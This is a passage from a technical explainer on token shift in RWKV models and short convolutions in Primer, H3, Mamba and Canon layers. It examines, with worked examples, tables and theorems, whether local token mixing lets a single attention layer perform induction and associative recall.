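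Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to fixed weights in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, because they judged that the lower loss per training step from input-dependent weights did not justify slower training and inference. They made their 1.5- and 2.9-billion-parameter models by removing the small token-shift networks from trained RWKV-6 models, then training on another 3.1 trillion tokens. RWKV-7 has six mixed vectors in time mixing and one in channel mixing. *HART* (2026), a time-series model that combines attention with RWKV, uses the RWKV-7 shift unchanged in both parts of the block.

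### Evidence about induction

The designers intended token shift to help with induction. Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that it makes induction heads possible within a single layer, because one head can collect information about the current and previous tokens in separate parts of the same vector. The RWKV-7 paper gives the same reason for keeping it. The algebra above shows that a single layer could do this, but a trained model may divide the computation differently.

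The original RWKV paper includes an experiment that traces information through a trained model, but it doesn't test this claim. Peng and colleagues (2023) gave a 430-million-parameter model a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and added noise to the tokens naming the tower. They then restored the original activations one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. The model retrieved the fact in layer 4, just after "The Eiffel", and carried it forward mostly in layer 20 to the point where it predicted the answer. The experiment concerns a fact learned in training rather than a sequence repeated in the text. It also restored each layer's states and activations together, so it can't separate the effect of token shift from that of the recurrent state.

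Besides induction, token shift could also be used to identify the first token. RWKV has no explicit position encoding, but the first token is the only one without a predecessor. The RWKV-7 paper uses this in a proof that four layers can recognize any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a finite number of states can check.

### Why recall lagged despite the shift

Token shift gives RWKV-4 information about the preceding token, but like other attention-free models, it needed wider vectors for longer sequences in MQAR, a test of associative recall. This suggests that induction needs more than information about the preceding token. RWKV's designers expected it to be weak at recalling details over long contexts, because all the information about the past has to pass through a single vector at each step.

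RWKV has limited storage space, and the formula for wkv_t also provides no way to look up a stored value by its key. An earlier position's weight depends on its key and its distance, not on the current token. The receptance only scales whole channels after the averaging, so it can't select positions as an attention query does.

Token shift puts A and B together at B's position, but the model still has to bind them by storing B so that A retrieves it. RWKV-4 could do this by reserving some channels for values that follow A and reading them only when A appears again. Each channel's average is a single number, so identifying B would take several channels. If it took 32, a layer with 2,048 channels could handle only 64 different keys, and training would have to fix those keys in advance. MQAR draws its keys from a vocabulary of thousands.

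RWKV-5 introduced a better form of binding. Each head keeps a matrix S and updates it by

S_t = diag(w) S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

where k_t and v_t are row vectors and w is now the fraction that each row retains. Leaving aside the decay and a special weight for the current token, reading the matrix with r_t gives the sum of (r_t · k_i) v_i over earlier positions. The receptance now works as a query. If token shift makes k_i a vector for A while v_i is a vector for B, the product stores B under A, and a later receptance for A retrieves it. The same matrix can store pairs that never appeared in training, as long as their keys are different enough.

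The state also grew, from 245,760 numbers to 3,244,032 in a model with 24 layers and 2,048 channels. Token shift takes up two vectors per layer in both versions, and RWKV-4 uses another only for numerical precision. The rest of the state, which holds the memory of older tokens, grew by a factor of 32. Peng and colleagues (2024) report that RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 were much better at MQAR than RWKV-4, and that RWKV-6 beat the established alternatives to transformers, including Mamba. Since RWKV-5 has the same token shift as RWKV-4, its improvement must come from other changes. The comparison can't separate the effect of better binding from that of the larger state, because both changed at once.

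Tests of RWKV-7 come closer to isolating the size of the state. This version also removes part of the old value stored under a key before it adds the new one, so that if C follows A later in the text, C can replace B. Peng and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models of different widths on MQAR. Every head has a matrix of 64 by 64 numbers, so a wider model has more heads, with the same token shift and the same form of binding. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

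| Width | Numbers in the state | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,192 | 98.43 | 95.01 | 72.93 |
| 128 | 16,384 | over 99 | over 99 | 94.97 |
| 256 | 32,768 | over 99 | over 99 | 98.97 |
| 512 | 65,536 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |

The smallest model solved the task almost perfectly with 64 pairs, so it had learned to bind keys to values. Its accuracy fell only with more pairs, which suggests that its capacity was the limit. With 256 pairs it still recalled about 187, which Peng and colleagues estimate as 0.55 bits of information per number in the state. Wider models also have more parameters and longer token vectors, so their larger state may not explain all of the improvement. Because all the models had two layers, the results don't show whether one layer is enough with token shift.

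The order of a prompt can also affect how well a model uses its limited state, because a model that has already read the question can store what is relevant to it. When Peng and colleagues (2023) put the question before the material instead of after it, a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-4 model's score on judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 44.2 to 74.8, with token shift unchanged. But on three other tasks, prompts adapted to RWKV raised scores by less than three points, and the new prompts also changed the wording.

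Some of the earlier recall gap may reflect poor training settings. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that Mamba and Hyena learned MQAR only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons could have missed entirely, while attention worked across a wide range. With finer tuning, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width, which had seemed impossible. If RWKV-4 is equally sensitive, its low scores understate what its design can do. For RWKV-7, Peng and colleagues report the best result from three learning rates, so its 73 per cent at the smallest width could also be lower than the model can achieve.

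## How do the short convolutions in Primer, H3, Mamba and Canon layers work?

Token shift gives each channel one weight for the current token and one for the token before it, and the two must add up to 1. A short convolution drops this constraint and usually reaches back two or three positions instead of one. In 2021, researchers at Google found Primer's convolution through an automated search that used no theory of induction. A year later, a group at Stanford designed one for H3 specifically to make associative recall possible without attention. Many recurrent language models, such as Mamba, now include a short convolution, and Canon layers add them throughout a block.

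### One channel by hand

A convolution replaces each number in a sequence with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, using the same weights at every position. A causal convolution uses only the current and earlier positions. A depthwise convolution treats each channel separately, so channel 5 of the output depends only on channel 5 of the input. With a kernel size of 4, the output of one channel is

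y_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_{t−1} + w_2 x_{t−2} + w_3 x_{t−3}

Suppose that the channel's weights are w_0 = 0.5, w_1 = 1, w_2 = −0.5 and w_3 = 0.25, and that everything before the first token counts as zero:

| Token | Input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 × 3 + 1 × (−1) − 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 | 1 |
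| 5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 | 4 |

The fifth output is 4, and the fifth token contributes only 0.5 of that. The weights 0, 1, 0, 0 would copy the previous token's value exactly, and 1, 0, 0, 0 would leave the channel unchanged. A layer can use both settings in different channels. Because the weights don't depend on the tokens, a convolution can't skip a comma to reach the word before it, as an attention head could.

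For vectors of d numbers, a convolution with a kernel size of 4 has 4d weights. An attention head of size d_h has four matrices of d × d_h weights, so it has d_h times as many weights, where d_h is usually 64. The convolution is smaller mostly because it treats the channels separately. A convolution that also mixed the channels would need 4d² weights, as many as a whole attention layer. During text generation, the model has to keep only the three latest inputs of each convolution.

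### Primer: a convolution found by search

In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) wanted to reduce the compute needed to train transformers. They wrote the transformer as a program of basic operations, such as additions, matrix multiplications and convolutions of several widths, and used an evolutionary search to modify it. At each step, the search changed a promising program at random, trained the new version for a limited time and measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. It tried about 25,000 programs. The search had to start from copies of the ordinary transformer, because 78 per cent of random programs of the same length became numerically unstable within five minutes of training.

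The best program differed from the transformer in many ways. To find out which changes mattered, So and colleagues added each one to an ordinary transformer and removed each one from Primer, in two separate codebases. Two changes helped in every case, and the simplified model Primer-EZ keeps only those two. One squares the output of the ReLU function in the MLP. The other applies a depthwise convolution with kernel size 3 to the queries, keys and values, right after the matrices that produce them. A wider MLP also helped every time, but only in small models.

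Wider convolutions and convolutions that mix channels brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. The result for wider convolutions is weak evidence that the useful information is in nearby positions. It doesn't show that three positions are better than two, because three was the narrowest width available to the search.

Only the smallest experiments tested the convolution without the squared ReLU. The models in these experiments had about 35 million parameters and trained for 24 hours on short passages of text. The speed-up is how much less computation a model needed to match the ordinary transformer's final perplexity.

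| Model | Perplexity | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 35.44 | – |
| Convolution before the projections | 34.34 | 1.54 |
| Convolution after the projections | 34.26 | 1.76 |
| Convolution after the projections and squared ReLU | 33.53 | 2.34 |
| Full Primer | 33.77 | 2.12 |

The convolution alone lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats, even though it slowed each training step by about 6 per cent. Placing it after the projections worked slightly better than before them. After a projection, each head has its own channels and so its own mixing weights, whereas RWKV's token shift mixes the input that all the heads share.

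Primer's best-known savings came from larger models. With 537 million parameters, Primer matched the original T5 architecture using 4.2 times less computation. With 1.9 billion, it needed a third of the computation of a transformer similar to GPT-3 XL. These savings can't all be attributed to the convolution, since the models also had the squared ReLU and other changes. Against a transformer with more modern components, the saving at 537 million parameters fell to a factor of 2. Such comparisons can also exaggerate savings, as So and colleagues point out, because a model of fixed size improves very slowly late in training. Training the baseline for longer therefore makes a better model's saving look larger.

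Convolutions on both queries and keys can let a head match two consecutive tokens at once, which smeared keys can't do. For example, half of a head's key channels could come from the token one position back and half from the token two back, while the matching query channels come from the current token and the one before it. If the text contains A B C, then D B E, and ends with A B, the query at the final B contains both B and A. It matches the key at C on both tokens but the key at E only on B, so the head can prefer C. The perplexities alone don't show whether trained heads do this.

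### H3: a shift and a product

A state-space model is a recurrent layer that updates a state x from an input u and computes an output y:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, found that existing state-space models were poor at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens in different places. Their H3 layer addresses both problems with two state-space models and two multiplications. It computes queries Q, keys K and values V, as attention does, and then

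output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

In the shift model, the matrix A moves every entry of the state down one place, and the new input takes the top place. The state then holds the last m inputs, [u_i, u_{i−1}, …, u_{i−m+1}], and C takes a weighted sum of them. This is equivalent to a causal convolution with kernel size m. H3's language models used a state size of 64, so their shift could reach 63 positions back, much further than later designs.

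The diagonal model multiplies each entry of its state by a separate factor at every step. If the factor is 1, the entry is a running total of all its inputs, so it can hold a value until the end of the text.

Fu and colleagues give an explicit construction that performs associative recall with a single H3 layer. Each key has its own head. In the head for key a, K and Q are 1 when the current token is a and 0 otherwise, and the shift model outputs the previous value of K. V contains a code for the current token if that token is a value. Taking the number itself as the code, the head processes the sequence a 2 c 4 a as follows:

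| Token | K | Shifted K | V | Shifted K × V | Running total | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The head multiplies the shifted key by the value, so it adds a number to the running total only if *a* came just before that number. It then multiplies the total by Q, so it outputs the total only when *a* appears again. Without the shift, K × V would always be zero, because no token is both *a* and a number, and the head would store nothing.

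If the values were stored as plain numbers, a second occurrence of the pair a 2 would wrongly raise the total to 4. Fu and colleagues instead use binary codes spread over two channels, so a repeated pair changes the size of the stored code but not its pattern. Their example also assumes that a key keeps the same value throughout the sequence. If a were first followed by 2 and later by 4, the head would add the two codes.

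One head per key would be impractical for a vocabulary of thousands, so H3 uses larger heads that many keys can share. Each head stores the outer product of the shifted key vector and the value vector. RWKV-5 later did the same, with token shift in place of the shift model. H3 shifts only the keys, as induction requires.

Fu and colleagues also sketch how two attention layers solve the task. In their sketch, the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and its attention weights approximate the shift matrix in H3. The shift model is therefore an explicit replacement for a previous-token head.

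They tested two-layer models on two small tasks. In the induction task, a special token appears in a sequence of 30 tokens, and when it appears again at the end, the model must give the token that followed it. The recall task has several key-value pairs in 20 tokens. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
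| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space models. On recall sequences of 40 tokens, twice the training length, H3 still scored 98.4 per cent. But these tests use a tiny vocabulary and a single query, and Arora and colleagues later showed that tests of this kind are so easy that they don't predict how a model handles real text.

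On web text, with about 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer. H3 differs from S4D in its multiplications as well as its shift, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shift contributed. In the worked example, the shift and the multiplications are useful only together.

### Mamba, GLA and Gated DeltaNet

*Mamba* (2023), the best-known descendant of H3, merges H3's layer and the MLP that usually follows it into one block. The block doubles the width of its input, then applies a depthwise convolution with a kernel size of 4, a smooth activation function called SiLU, and a selective state-space model. It then multiplies the result by a separate gate. The convolution comes from H3's shift model, and the activation function replaces H3's multiplication of shifted keys and values.

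The selective state-space model reintroduces multiplication in another form. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every position, but in Mamba, B, C and a step size Δ depend on the current input. At each position, the model adds the product of B and the input to its state, and later reads the state by multiplying it by C. B therefore works like a key, the input like a value and C like a query.

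This helps to explain why the convolution is still useful. Without it, B and the input in the first layer would both come from the same token, so the model could store a token only under itself. With the convolution, some channels can carry the current token and others the previous one, so B can depend on the previous token while the input contains the current one.

The effect is easiest to see in a special case in which the state holds one number per channel. The update then becomes

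g_t = σ(Linear(x_t))

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

The gate g_t determines how much of the current input replaces the state. To store "Potter" after "Harry", the layer needs a gate that opens at "Potter" because the previous token was "Harry". A gate computed from the convolved input can do this, but one that depends only on the current token can't. The gate can then stay closed to preserve the state for as long as needed.

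The induction test in *Mamba* used two-layer models trained on sequences of 256 tokens, with a vocabulary of 16. Mamba solved the task perfectly, even on sequences of more than a million tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. None of the other models, including transformers with various position encodings, worked beyond twice the training length. Mamba's vectors had 64 numbers, half as many as those of the other models.

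*Mamba* attributes this result to the selective state-space model, which can ignore everything between the item to remember and the point where it is needed. That is a reasonable explanation for the million-token result, because a convolution of size 4 can't carry information that far. But all the Mamba models in the test had the convolution, so the result doesn't show whether they could have learned the task without it. The test also requires the model to remember only one item, though for a long time, whereas MQAR requires it to remember many at once.

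The state of gated linear attention (GLA) is a matrix to which each token adds the product of its key and value, much as in RWKV-5. GLA originally had no convolution, but according to Allen-Zhu, its developers added a short one to their code after publishing the design. Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which also corrects what its state already stores for a key, has a short convolution too. Both models apply the convolution right after the projections, as Primer does, but GLA follows it with SiLU.

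Allen-Zhu gives another reason why such models benefit. GLA compresses all earlier tokens into one fixed-size state, so the nearest tokens, which are often the most important, must share its limited space with the rest. A convolution gives the model an exact copy of the nearest tokens.

### Canon layers

Primer, H3 and Mamba all keep their convolution inside the attention or recurrent part of a block. Allen-Zhu treats it as a separate component that could go anywhere. A Canon layer takes any vector h_t in the model and computes

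h'_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3}

The first h_t is the residual connection, which passes the original vector through unchanged. The other terms are a causal depthwise convolution with a kernel size of 4. There are four places for it in a transformer block:

| Position | What the layer mixes | Channels at width d | Weights at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The normalized input to attention | d | 3,072 |
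| B | The queries, keys and values | 3d | 9,216 |
| C | The normalized input to the MLP | d | 3,072 |
| D | The vectors inside the MLP, before the activation function | 16d/3 | 16,384 |

The figures for D apply to a gated MLP, the type used in Llama models. A model can use any combination of the four layers, and Canon-ABCD uses them all. At this width, the full set adds 31,744 weights to each block, or about 0.45 per cent. This share falls as models grow, because the number of convolution weights is proportional to d and the number of matrix weights is proportional to d². Allen-Zhu puts the share at 0.07 to 0.15 per cent in models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

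Positions A and C resemble RWKV's token shift, which also mixes the inputs to both halves of a block. However, RWKV learns separate mixing weights for keys and values, while at position A the queries, keys and values all come from the same mixture. For induction, the key matrix then has to extract the previous token from this mixture, and the value matrix has to extract the current one. At position B, the queries, keys and values each have their own weights, so the model can shift only the keys.

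Like token shifts, Canon layers reach further when stacked. The four Canon layers in a block could together pass information 12 positions forward, so a 12-block model could in principle carry a signal 144 positions through its Canon layers alone, though the signal would weaken along the way.

### Which parts of the design matter

Allen-Zhu compared versions of the Canon layer on synthetic tasks that small models can learn from scratch. These include following chains of links between items, working through a network of dependencies, memorizing invented biographies, doing modular arithmetic and generating sentences from an artificial grammar. The main ablations used transformers with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, with either rotary position encoding (RoPE) or no position encoding (NoPE). All versions had the same training budget, so the results show which designs learn fastest. A design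 that failed might still succeed with more training.

On one version of the chain-following task, an ordinary RoPE model almost always failed on questions with four links, while the model with the full set of Canon layers (Canon-ABCD) correctly answered more than half of the questions with eight links.

#### The residual connection

Without the residual connection, transformers learned more slowly and less stably. The connection changes where training starts, but not what the layer can compute. For example, a layer with the connection and w_0 = 0.2 is the same as one without it and w_0 = 1.2. When the initial weights are small, a layer with the connection starts out leaving each vector almost unchanged, whereas a plain convolution starts out shrinking the current token's vector and adding a random mixture of its neighbors' vectors.

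#### Activation functions

Mamba and GLA apply SiLU after their convolutions, but adding it to Canon layers brought no noticeable benefit. Allen-Zhu attributes this to attention and the MLP already supplying enough nonlinearity. That explanation may not apply to the original Mamba, whose block has no separate MLP.

#### Fixed random weights

Canon layers improved performance substantially even when their weights were random and fixed. This may be because the convolution mainly needs to let later matrices tell the neighboring tokens apart, which doesn't require learning a precise shift. Suppose the vector for A has 768 entries of equal size, and the weights in w_1 are random with an average of zero. Then w_1 ⊙ A is almost at right angles to A, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04. A later matrix can therefore distinguish "preceded by A" from "is A". Bietti and colleagues showed that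 a random value matrix does the same for a previous-token head.

Using the same weight for all channels removes this advantage. Allen-Zhu reports that a mixture such as h_t + 0.4h_{t−1} + 0.2h_{t−2} + 0.1h_{t−3} can make a model worse. In such a mixture, as in a smeared key, a previous A differs from a current A only in size. Smeared keys do less damage because they mix only the keys, and each head can set its own weight.

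An earlier experiment that led to Canon layers supports this reading. Instead of learning an attention pattern, each attention head averaged the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or more tokens with equal weights. On grammar tasks, this model beat a GPT-2 model with absolute position embeddings and came close to one with RoPE. Each head still had its own value and output matrices, which could change the direction of the averaged vector.

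#### Placement, and the comparison with Primer

Each of the four positions helped, and their benefits added up, but Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the gain. The convolution doesn't have to be inside attention. Canon-AC, which leaves attention and the MLP unchanged, did much better than a convolution placed where Primer puts it, with no residual connection. Canon-AC used 8d weights per block instead of 12d, so extra parameters can't explain its advantage.

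However, this comparison changes two things at once, because Canon-AC has a residual connection as well as a different placement. It also uses a different measure from the original Primer experiments, in which So and colleagues judged their models mainly by perplexity on real text. They found the squared ReLU to be the more effective of Primer's two main changes. On Allen-Zhu's tasks, the squared ReLU helped ordinary MLPs slightly and harmed gated ones, and both effects were negligible compared with that of Canon layers. The two sets of results are compatible if local mixing matters more for tasks that require several steps of retrieval than for predicting ordinary text.

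Position D is less practical in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. Neighboring tokens often go to different experts, so the convolution would have to mix vectors across experts. Allen-Zhu used only positions A, B and C in these models.

#### Cost

Canon layers slow a model more than you would expect from their number of weights, because much of the time goes into moving vectors to and from memory. In a simple implementation of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Canon-ABCD made text generation 20.8 per cent slower, and Canon-AC made it 7 per cent slower. Allen-Zhu later combined each convolution with a neighboring operation, which avoids some of these transfers. The full set of Canon layers then made each training step 2.1 to 3.3 per cent longer.

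The very large open models that now include short convolutions use only some of these positions. Inkling applies them to keys and values, and Marin only to keys. Neither applies them to queries, and Xu and colleagues also found no benefit in shifting queries. Both models also apply convolutions to the outputs of attention and the MLP, just before these are added to the residual stream, rather than to the inputs as in positions A and C.

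### The designs side by side

The table gives the reach of a single layer. "Free" weights can take any value, including negative ones, and don't have to add up to 1.

| Design | What it mixes | Where | Positions back | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys | Keys | Inside attention, after the projection | 1 | One learned number per head; the two shares add up to 1 |
| KV shifting | Keys and values | Inside attention, after the projections | 1 | Four free numbers per set of keys and values |
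| Token shift (RWKV-4, 5 and 7) | The inputs to both parts of a block | Before the projections | 1 | One learned number per channel; the two shares add up to 1 |
| Token shift (RWKV-6) | The inputs to both parts of a block | Before the projections | 1 | As above, but time mixing computes the shares from the two tokens |
| Primer | Queries, keys and values | Inside attention, after the projections | 2 | Three free numbers per channel |
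| H3 | Keys, which it then multiplies by the values | Before the long-term state | Up to 63 | One free number per channel and position |
| Mamba | The input to the state-space model | After the input projection | 3 | Four free numbers per channel, then SiLU |
| GLA with convolution | Queries, keys and values | After the projections | 3 | Four free numbers per channel, then SiLU |
| Canon layers | Any of the vectors at A, B, C and D | Before or inside attention and the MLP | 3 | Four free numbers per channel, plus a residual connection |

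## Can a single layer perform induction once neighbouring tokens are mixed?

Local mixing can put information about A into B's key without an earlier attention layer, so one layer should be enough for induction. The one-layer models with smeared keys and KV shifting already suggest this. Mathematical results show how far a single ordinary layer falls short of induction, and small experiments test which vectors a model has to mix to make up the difference.

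### How large an ordinary layer would have to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, asked how large a single ordinary layer must be to perform induction without errors. For every token in a sequence, their task requires the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this only if

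h × m × p ≥ c × n

Here h is the number of heads, m the width of the vectors, p the number of bits in each number and n the length of the sequence. The constant c doesn't depend on n, so doubling the sequence length doubles the required product. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and width, and precision that grows only logarithmically with n.

The proof turns induction into a game between two players. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know Alice's i-th bit. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know i, so her message has to settle every bit and can't be shorter than k bits. Sanford and colleagues then write the game as a sequence in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark.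 If Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The final question mark has occurred once before, and a 0 followed it. A model that performs induction therefore outputs 0, which is the bit Bob wanted.

Suppose a one-layer transformer could do this. Both players know the query at the last position, because it comes from a question mark. In an ordinary layer, the key and value at each position depend only on the token there and its position, so Alice can compute the weighted average of the values at her own positions without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends Bob this average, which is m numbers, and the total weight, which is one more. Bob combines these with the average and total weight from his own positions to get the layer's output. Alice's message has roughly h × m × p bits, and since it gives Bob his answer, it can't be much shorter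 than k bits, where k is half the length of the sequence.

The argument holds for any functions that compute the queries, keys and values, regardless of what the MLP does afterwards. Rotary position encoding doesn't help, because it changes each query and key separately.

Local mixing invalidates the argument. If the key at each of Alice's positions also contains the previous token, the attention weight there depends on Bob's tokens, so Alice can no longer compute her average in advance. She would have to send her bits one by one. However, the argument's failure doesn't prove that one layer is enough.

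### What the limit leaves open

The theorem sets a minimum size for a single layer to perform induction, but doesn't make it impossible. A layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number holds 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288 bits. A sequence of 8,192 tokens in the game contains about 4,096 of Alice's bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a layer. Longer texts would raise the requirement, and so would a realistic vocabulary, because each answer would then carry more than one bit. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that limits of this kind never show that a given number of heads must fail at every width and precision.

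The preprint *Phase Space Attention* (2026) derives a limit that extra width can't remove, but for a narrower case. A single head, whose keys contain only their own tokens, processes a text of T random tokens in which the last token, A, has one earlier copy, followed by B. The probability that the head gives its highest score to B's position is then at most about 1/T. Nothing in B's key marks it as following A, so the head can at best exclude the earlier A and select at random among the other positions. This limit applies only to where one head attends. A layer could still gather much of the text into one vector and leave the MLP to find the answer, as Allen-Zhu pointed out.

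In Allen-Zhu's copying test, one ordinary layer needed vectors of 128 numbers to copy perfectly, while two layers needed 16. A single layer with Canon layers also copied perfectly with 16. Since the number of weights in a matrix grows with the square of the vector length, the ordinary one-layer model's matrices had about 64 times as many weights as those of the one-layer model with Canon layers.

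Allen-Zhu does not present 128 as a strict lower bound, and a test at one length can't show whether the necessary width grows in proportion to the length of the text, as one would expect from the theorem. Copying is also a looser test of induction than recall, because if the passage always has the same length, a head can find the next token by attending a fixed distance back, without matching any tokens.

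### A proof that one mixed layer is enough

*On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single attention layer can solve associative recall if it has short convolutions on its queries, keys and values. Each head has separate filters for its queries, keys and values. Each filter has one weight per position, shared across all channels, much like KV shifting extended over more tokens.

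For ordinary recall, the filters only have to reproduce the induction setting of KV shifting. Longer texts again require larger attention scores, but Li and colleagues show that the required scaling factor grows only logarithmically with text length.

Their theorem also covers a harder task, in which the model has to find an earlier copy of the last N tokens and return the token that followed it. This requires a filter on the queries as well as the keys. The query becomes a weighted sum of the last N tokens, and the key at each position becomes a sum of the N tokens before that position, with the same weights. With N = 2 and weights of 1 for the later token and 0.5 for the earlier one, the pair A B becomes B + 0.5A and B A becomes A + 0.5B, so a head can tell them apart. With equal weights, both pairs would become A + B, and their order would be lost. Li and colleagues prove that almost any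 set of weights works once the model scales each mixture to the same length, so the model doesn't need to learn a precise filter.

The same theorem has a second solution, in which the keys stay in place and each position receives the value of the *next* token. KV shifting avoids this look-ahead. The head attends equally to the earlier A, which now carries B's value, and the final A, which has no next token and contributes nothing. This gives half of B's vector, which the value matrix doubles.

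Li and colleagues also studied what a trained model of this second kind must look like. They took a single head without an MLP, allowed its value filter to reach forward and backward, and required the weights to be zero or positive. If such a model solves recall at one text length with a small enough error, its filter must be close to an exact one-step look-ahead, and its attention must be split almost evenly between the two copies of A. The same solution then works at other lengths, though the theorem's error bound grows with the length.

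In experiments, a one-layer model with convolutions learned recall on sequences of 128 tokens and remained perfect on longer ones. The two-layer alternatives, including Mamba and ordinary attention, did not. On MQAR, with vectors of 64 numbers, the one-layer model did better than the two-layer models at every length tested. The other designs had an extra layer in every comparison, so the advantage can't come from depth.

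### Which vectors need the convolution?

Li and colleagues' work prompted Okpekpe and Orvieto to add a convolution to a one-layer transformer and test it on MQAR. They placed it before the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, first for all three and then for each one separately:

| One-layer model | Accuracy on MQAR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 2% |
| Convolution for queries, keys and values | 99% |
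| Convolution for keys only | 99% |
| Convolution for values only | 99% |
| Convolution for queries only | 2% |

Each layer consisted of attention followed by an MLP. The training set had 100,000 sequences with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and Okpekpe and Orvieto chose the best of several learning rates for each model. The differences are probably too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs.

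#### What ordinary attention learned

Ordinary one-layer attention did no better when Okpekpe and Orvieto widened its vectors from 64 to 2,048 numbers. It recalled about one pair per sequence on average, however many pairs the sequence held. Citing Sanford and colleagues, they suggest that a single layer has too little memory. But widening the vectors 32-fold should have eased a shortage of memory, and the shortest sequences held only four pairs.

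A model that chose at random among the values in the text would also get one correct answer per sequence on average. With 64 pairs, the most in these tests, its accuracy would be 1.6 per cent, close to the 2 per cent in the table. The layer may have learned which tokens could be answers without learning which answer belongs to which key.

This would also explain an odd feature of training. The one-layer transformer's loss dropped suddenly, much as it does when induction heads form in deeper models, but its accuracy hardly changed. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that training was pushing the layer to form induction heads, which it lacked the means to use. Learning to guess among the values would produce a similar curve. Each sequence in the run they show had 16 pairs, so narrowing the choice from 8,192 tokens to 16 would lower the loss by about 6.2 nats but raise the accuracy only to about 6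 per cent.

#### Why keys work and queries do not

Compare two texts that end in the same way:

A 4 B 3 … A

A 3 B 4 … A

The answer is 4 in the first text and 3 in the second. To copy the right token, a head has to give more attention to the 4 in the first text and to the 3 in the second.

Without position encoding, an ordinary layer gives these two tokens the same scores in both texts, so it is wrong in one of them. Position encoding can't fix this in general, because the pair with A may be anywhere in the list.

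A convolution on the queries mixes the tokens just before the final A into its query. These tokens are also the same in both texts, so the two scores still don't change. The convolution adds information about what preceded the final A, but induction requires information about what preceded the 4 and the 3.

A convolution on the keys provides that. In the first text, the key at the 4 contains A and the key at the 3 contains B. In the second text, it is the other way round. A query for A can then match the number that came after A in either text.

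A convolution on the queries helps only when the model must match several tokens in a row, as in Li and colleagues' harder task.

#### The puzzle of the values

The 99 per cent result for values is harder to explain, since a convolution on the values doesn't change the attention scores. The head still can't choose correctly between the 4 and the 3 in the two texts above.

The layer can still easily find the earlier A, and that would be enough if the value at A's position contained the next token, which is the second solution of Li and colleagues. A convolution that covers positions on both sides of the current one would put the next token there, and many standard implementations center the kernel unless the programmer adds padding on one side. Okpekpe and Orvieto don't report the kernel size or whether their convolution is causal, and they don't explain why it works on the values.

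Looking ahead would be harmless in a recall task, because the answer has already appeared in the list by the time the model has to output it, but it would break the causal mask in a language model.

If the convolution was causal, the layer must have used a less direct method. In the first text, the value at the 4 contains a trace of A, and in the second text the value at the 3 does. If a head always gives more attention to a 4 than to a 3, the trace of A in its output will be stronger in the first text, and the MLP could infer the answer from that strength. With thousands of possible values and up to 64 pairs in one vector, this seems much harder to learn than attending to the right position. The head would also not be an induction head in the usual sense.

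A look ahead is therefore the more likely explanation, but only checking the implementation would settle it. The result for keys holds either way, because a kernel that covers tokens on both sides also includes the previous token.

### Counting what followed

Each key in a recall task has one correct value, but in ordinary text different tokens can follow the same word, and a good prediction has to account for how often each of them did. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, studied a simple version of this problem using sequences from random Markov chains.

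In a Markov chain of order 1, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Bondaschi and colleagues drew new probabilities for every sequence, mostly with just two symbols, 0 and 1. A model can't memorize the probabilities during training and has to estimate them from the sequence in front of it. If the current symbol has already had a successor n times in the sequence, and that successor was j in n_j of those cases, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

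(n_j + β) / (n + 2β)

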